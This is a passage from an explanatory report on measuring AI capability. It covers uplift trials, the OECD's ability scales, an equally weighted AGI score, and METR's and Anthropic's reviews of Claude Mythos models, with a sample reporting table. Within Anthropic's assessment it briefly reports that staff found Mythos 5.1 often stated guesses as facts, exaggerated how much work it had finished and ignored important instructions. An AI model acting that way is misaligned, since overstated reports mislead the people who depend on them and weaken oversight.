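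This kind of speed-up needn't match the growth in time horizons. Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 were released at most about five months apart, and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 2.6-fold in five months. But a person working with an agent still has to read its output, decide what to try next and notice mistakes, and a better model may not shorten those steps much. The difference between 1.8 and 2.6 could also be chance, since there is only one task.

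#### Turning trials into a series

Evaluators could link such trials much as they link benchmarks. If Fable 5 is 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 on a set of tasks, and a later model is 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5, then the later model is about 2.7 times as fast as Opus 4.6. Participants wouldn't have to work without AI or use a model from two years ago. But errors multiply along the chain, so each link would need many more participants and tasks than a pilot.

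*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, suggests a different baseline. Evaluators would estimate how long each task would take a person without AI, then time people doing it with the latest model. For example, the post estimates that a basic JavaScript interpreter would have taken a programmer 80 hours in 2022. It also estimates that testing each new model on 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost around $10,000, or perhaps ten times that with experts in fields such as AI research.

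This method would estimate the speed-up over unaided work, which METR's pilot can't, but it relies on guesses about how long the work would take without AI. As with time horizons, a consistent error in those guesses would cancel out when comparing two models. Engineers would also need a different task for each model, because someone who has already built an interpreter will build a second one faster whichever model they use.

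## Turning scores into a statement of capability level

In September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.20 to 169.00. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), this put it slightly above Claude Opus 5 (160.73) and Claude Mythos 5 (159.46), though the intervals overlap so much that the order is uncertain. The score doesn't help someone decide whether the model could run a research project.

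An evaluator can use the ECI's formula to convert an index value back into expected scores on the benchmarks behind it, but not to state what a model can do outside those benchmarks. That requires linking scores to a description of ability. The OECD describes levels of ability in words, Hendrycks and colleagues calculate a percentage of human ability, and METR weighs mixed evidence for and against a specific claim.

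### Described levels: the OECD AI Capability Indicators

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They rate AI on nine scales:

- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
- creativity
- metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking
- knowledge, learning and memory
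- vision
- manipulation, meaning the handling of objects
- robotic intelligence

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* argues for rating abilities instead of work tasks because a list of tasks would be too long to understand easily, and because most tasks require several abilities that AI may have to different degrees. The OECD also expects scales based on human abilities to stay useful longer than benchmarks, because human abilities change little.

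Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with a search engine. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between describe different kinds of performance. On a hypothetical reading scale, level 2 might be answering routine questions about a contract, and level 3 might be noticing when two clauses conflict. A model that improves from 80% to 95% on routine questions would still be at level 2.

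#### How experts assign the levels

About 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts rate AI on each scale at the highest level where its performance is robust and reliable. Benchmarks help most with the middle levels, and the experts judge whether each one is relevant to the ability being rated. Few tests exist for the higher levels, or for areas such as creativity and social interaction, so there the experts use competitions, studies of individual systems and their own judgement.

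The published ratings put AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale, according to the OECD. But the experts finalised them in November 2024, before GPT-5 and the 2026 occupational test results. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026. The original ratings are poor evidence of what AI can do now, so anyone who quotes them should give their date.

Even with regular updates, five levels would be too few to measure the rate of progress. AI could improve a great deal within level 3 without its rating changing, and then reach level 4 because of one small gain.

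The ratings also describe the state of the art across all AI systems. The language rating may be based on a language model and the manipulation rating on a robot, even if no single product combines the two. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so level 4 may be much harder to reach on one scale than on another.

#### From levels to occupations

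The levels become more useful when an evaluator compares them with what jobs require. The OECD outlined this comparison when it introduced the indicators, and has since developed it into an AI Capability Gap index that covers all nine scales. Suppose AI is at level 3 in language and level 2 in social interaction. A clerical job that requires those levels has no gap on either scale. A management job that requires level 4 in both has a gap of one level in language and two in social interaction.

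The OECD found that current AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of occupations involving routine information processing and administrative work. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that the index covers roughly 900 occupations and that the gap between AI capabilities and job requirements has effectively closed for office and administrative support workers. It concludes that these workers are at risk of displacement now. However, the OECD designed the measure to assess how AI may affect work over the next 5 to 10 years, and its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* cautions that the actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation and how organisations change.

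A closed gap is also indirect evidence of what AI can do, because it comes from comparing ratings of general abilities rather than from observing an AI do a clerk's work. Mercor found almost no benchmark coverage of the tasks of legal secretaries and court clerks. The gap index is therefore a good way to choose which occupations to test next, but it can't replace direct tests.

### A percentage of human ability

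Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the full range of things human minds can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) makes this more specific by requiring AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from people's test results. Hendrycks and colleagues selected ten abilities and weighted each at 10%, so an AI with full marks in all ten would score 100% and count as AGI.

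| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

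These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its scores for a frontier model from Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so newer models can't raise their totals by improving in either area. Of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked, 22 were for the three memory abilities.

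A score of 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 could do 57% of an adult's work. A person who couldn't form new long-term memories would struggle in almost any job, but an AI agent can partly make up for this by saving notes to a file. Full marks in reading and writing also don't guarantee usable reports. Experts preferred a professional's work to GPT-5's in more than half of GDPval comparisons.

#### Objections to equal weights

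In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) considers the framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects to the equal weights. An AI that scored 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories would get 9 points from the two abilities together. Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions should count as generally intelligent, however fast it is. He adds that many models have this limitation, and that very long inputs or lookups in external storage mask it.

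The problem arises because the total is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out in proposing an alternative. A geometric mean would penalise uneven abilities, but it would give GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero because neither could store long-term memories. An evaluator could avoid this by replacing zeros with a small number, but the score would then depend heavily on the number chosen.

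| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 ÷ GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% | 2.1 |
| Geometric mean, zeros counted as 1% | 9% | 39% | 4.2 |
| Geometric mean, zeros counted as 0.1% | 4% | 31% | 8.3 |

An equally weighted score also depends on how the evaluator divides up the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing and retrieving long-term memories as separate abilities. If they had combined the two and averaged their scores, GPT-5 would have scored 61% across nine abilities.

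The choice of which abilities to include matters even more. A standard list in the psychological literature has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half of the weight to sensory and motor skills. With that method, an AI that got full marks for every cognitive ability but couldn't sense or move anything would score 50%. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a lack of motor skills wouldn't lower its score.

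*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of AGI, credits the ten-ability framework with fixing its list of abilities in advance, so that nobody can declare that a system has reached AGI by picking the abilities it happens to be good at. But the audit distinguishes the theory behind the framework, which predates the debate about AGI, from the later decisions about how to test AI and weight the results. Evidence that the theory describes people well doesn't justify giving speed the same weight as reasoning. The framework also doesn't require AI to transfer its abilities to new conditions.

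Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten scores equally to reward breadth, which is reasonable for a definition of general intelligence. For most other purposes, the separate scores are more useful than the total, for the same reasons that favour ability profiles over a single score.

### Expert judgement over mixed evidence

In its reviews of Anthropic's models, METR assesses how far a model could automate AI research and development. Its staff collect several kinds of evidence and decide what the evidence supports, without a formula.

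#### Claude Mythos 5: no upper limit

For its June 2026 review of Claude Mythos 5, METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on its capabilities. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. It failed too rarely for METR to establish an upper limit from these tasks.

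METR therefore had to rely on other evidence. Mythos 5 sometimes misunderstood subtle instructions in difficult tasks. In a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. Its results were also consistent with the existing trend, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported this. METR concluded that the model was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks, and said that a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information from Anthropic.

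#### Claude Mythos 5.1: more evidence, same conclusion

METR had far more information for its September review of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and let METR interview a member of staff. METR also had ten working days to run its own tests:

- **Budget NanoGPT Speedrun**, a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.
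- **Sunlight**, which requires an agent to do open-ended research and write a report.
- **Language Model Conceptual Argumentation**, which tests reasoning about conceptual arguments.

Mythos 5.1 did much better on the speedrun than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. METR thought this could reflect an above-trend increase in some of the skills AI research requires, but also that Anthropic might have trained the models on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on the other two tests, which call for the most judgement. The Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had the same impression of its weaknesses.

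METR weighed the three test results according to the skills the work needs. An average would have let the strong speedrun result offset the weaker ones. In the speedrun, the model can measure its progress constantly. Much real AI research offers less feedback, and that feedback takes more resources to get, so researchers have to predict which experiments are worth running. METR therefore gave the model's weaker judgement more weight than its speedrun result, and reached the same conclusion about projects of several weeks as it had for Mythos 5.

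The two models could have differed in capability despite the identical wording. A model could do 90% of a long project, or finish one project in three, and still be unable to automate such projects "fully and reliably". The conclusion rules out only a very high level of capability, so models could improve for several generations before METR had to change it. METR's other conclusions about Mythos 5.1 are more informative. METR expected the model to be more capable than the public models of the time and to speed up researchers noticeably, probably by more than Mythos Preview had.

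Readers can't check all of the reasoning, because METR wasn't allowed to disclose one source that it used to gain confidence about the upper limit of the model's capabilities. METR says that Anthropic didn't pay for the review but could review and edit the draft before METR approved the final text.

#### How Anthropic judged the same model

Under Anthropic's safety policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. In September, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 met neither condition.

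The index played only a small part in this decision. It helped Anthropic judge whether progress had accelerated, but the most important evidence was that staff, who had used the model every day, didn't think it was close to replacing them. They found that it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much work it had finished and ignored important instructions. Anthropic no longer gives much weight to its older automated tests of AI research, because recent models have passed the best human results on many of them.

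Anthropic also used an internal test called CoBench, which gives a model the company's code, logs and messages from a past date. The model has to find the causes of problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that and slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. A score of 85% wouldn't prove that a model could replace researchers, who do much more than diagnose faults, but stating the figure in advance makes the judgement easier to check.

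#### Disagreement about the threshold

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls such decisions "a function of vibes". He says Anthropic collects a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up a little and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks the decisions are usually good, but he wants Anthropic to specify what result on its biology tests would have changed its decision. He also disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, didn't cross the threshold for automated research.

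METR partly supports him. It thought the company's mid-July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold, but it agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. A report should state capability and risk separately, because a model can cross a capability threshold and still pose a low risk.

Anthropic and METR also interpreted the trend differently. In September, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a one-time jump that had moved the trend line up without making it steeper. In November, METR estimated a faster rate of progress. More access didn't remove the uncertainty because, as METR acknowledges, much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations.

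METR (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 improved substantially over Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR's observations dated from 23 September and used limited information, so it refers readers to the November assessment for a fuller picture. The date of an expert judgement and the access the experts had therefore matter as much as its wording.

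### A reporting entry

Evaluators can make their judgements easier to check by stating the claim before presenting the evidence. METR (2026) began its review of Claude Opus 5.5 with two claims to assess: that using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and that AI had already done so while the company was developing the model.

The table shows how an evaluator could report two very different claims in the same format. The first uses the Remote Labor Index results from July 2026, and the second uses METR's review of Mythos 5.1.

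| | Freelance work | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| **Model and date** | Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
| **Claim** | It can complete about one in six projects like those in the index to a standard that clients would accept | It probably can't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks |
| **Tests and weights** | 240 projects with equal weight, mostly design, video, audio and 3D models | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and three tests, with no fixed weights |
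| **Interval** | 15.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 21% | "Likely", with no percentage |
| **Human comparison** | At least as good as the freelancer's work, according to most of three graders | Below experts on the two tests that need the most judgement |
| **Elicitation** | Up to 24 hours and $150 per project, professional software and a second agent to criticise the work | Ten working days of testing, with access to the model's visible reasoning |
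| **Conflicting evidence** | The newer Fable 5.1 did none of Epoch AI's 11 office tasks to an employee's standard | Very strong speedrun result, possibly helped by training on similar tasks |
| **What would change the judgement** | A result well outside the interval on a new sample of similar projects | Expert-level results on both judgement tests, or several long projects completed without help |

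The entry for freelance work is more precise, but its interval covers only chance variation in which projects the index includes. It doesn't cover differences between graders or between freelance projects and other remote work. The claim is therefore limited to "projects like those in the index" and would not hold if shortened to "AI can do 16% of remote work".

The word "likely" in the entry for AI research could mean anything from 60% to 95%. A probability, even a rough one, would be more useful because others could check the evaluator's record. If an evaluator made 20 such claims at 85% confidence, about 17 should turn out correct.

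Elicitation matters more for claims about what a model can't do than for claims about what it can. A single well-documented success shows that a model can do a task at least sometimes, even if the set-up was unusual, but a failure may only reflect weak elicitation. An evaluator who reports that a model can't do something should describe what they tried, including the scaffold and the budget for each attempt.

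The last row is the hardest to fill in. METR's summary doesn't specify which results would reverse its conclusion about Mythos 5.1, so the conditions in the table are only suggestions. Anthropic's 85% threshold on CoBench comes closer to what belongs there, because the company published it before any model had reached it. If a future model passes 85% and Anthropic still considers it unable to replace researchers, the company will have to explain which other evidence outweighed the score.
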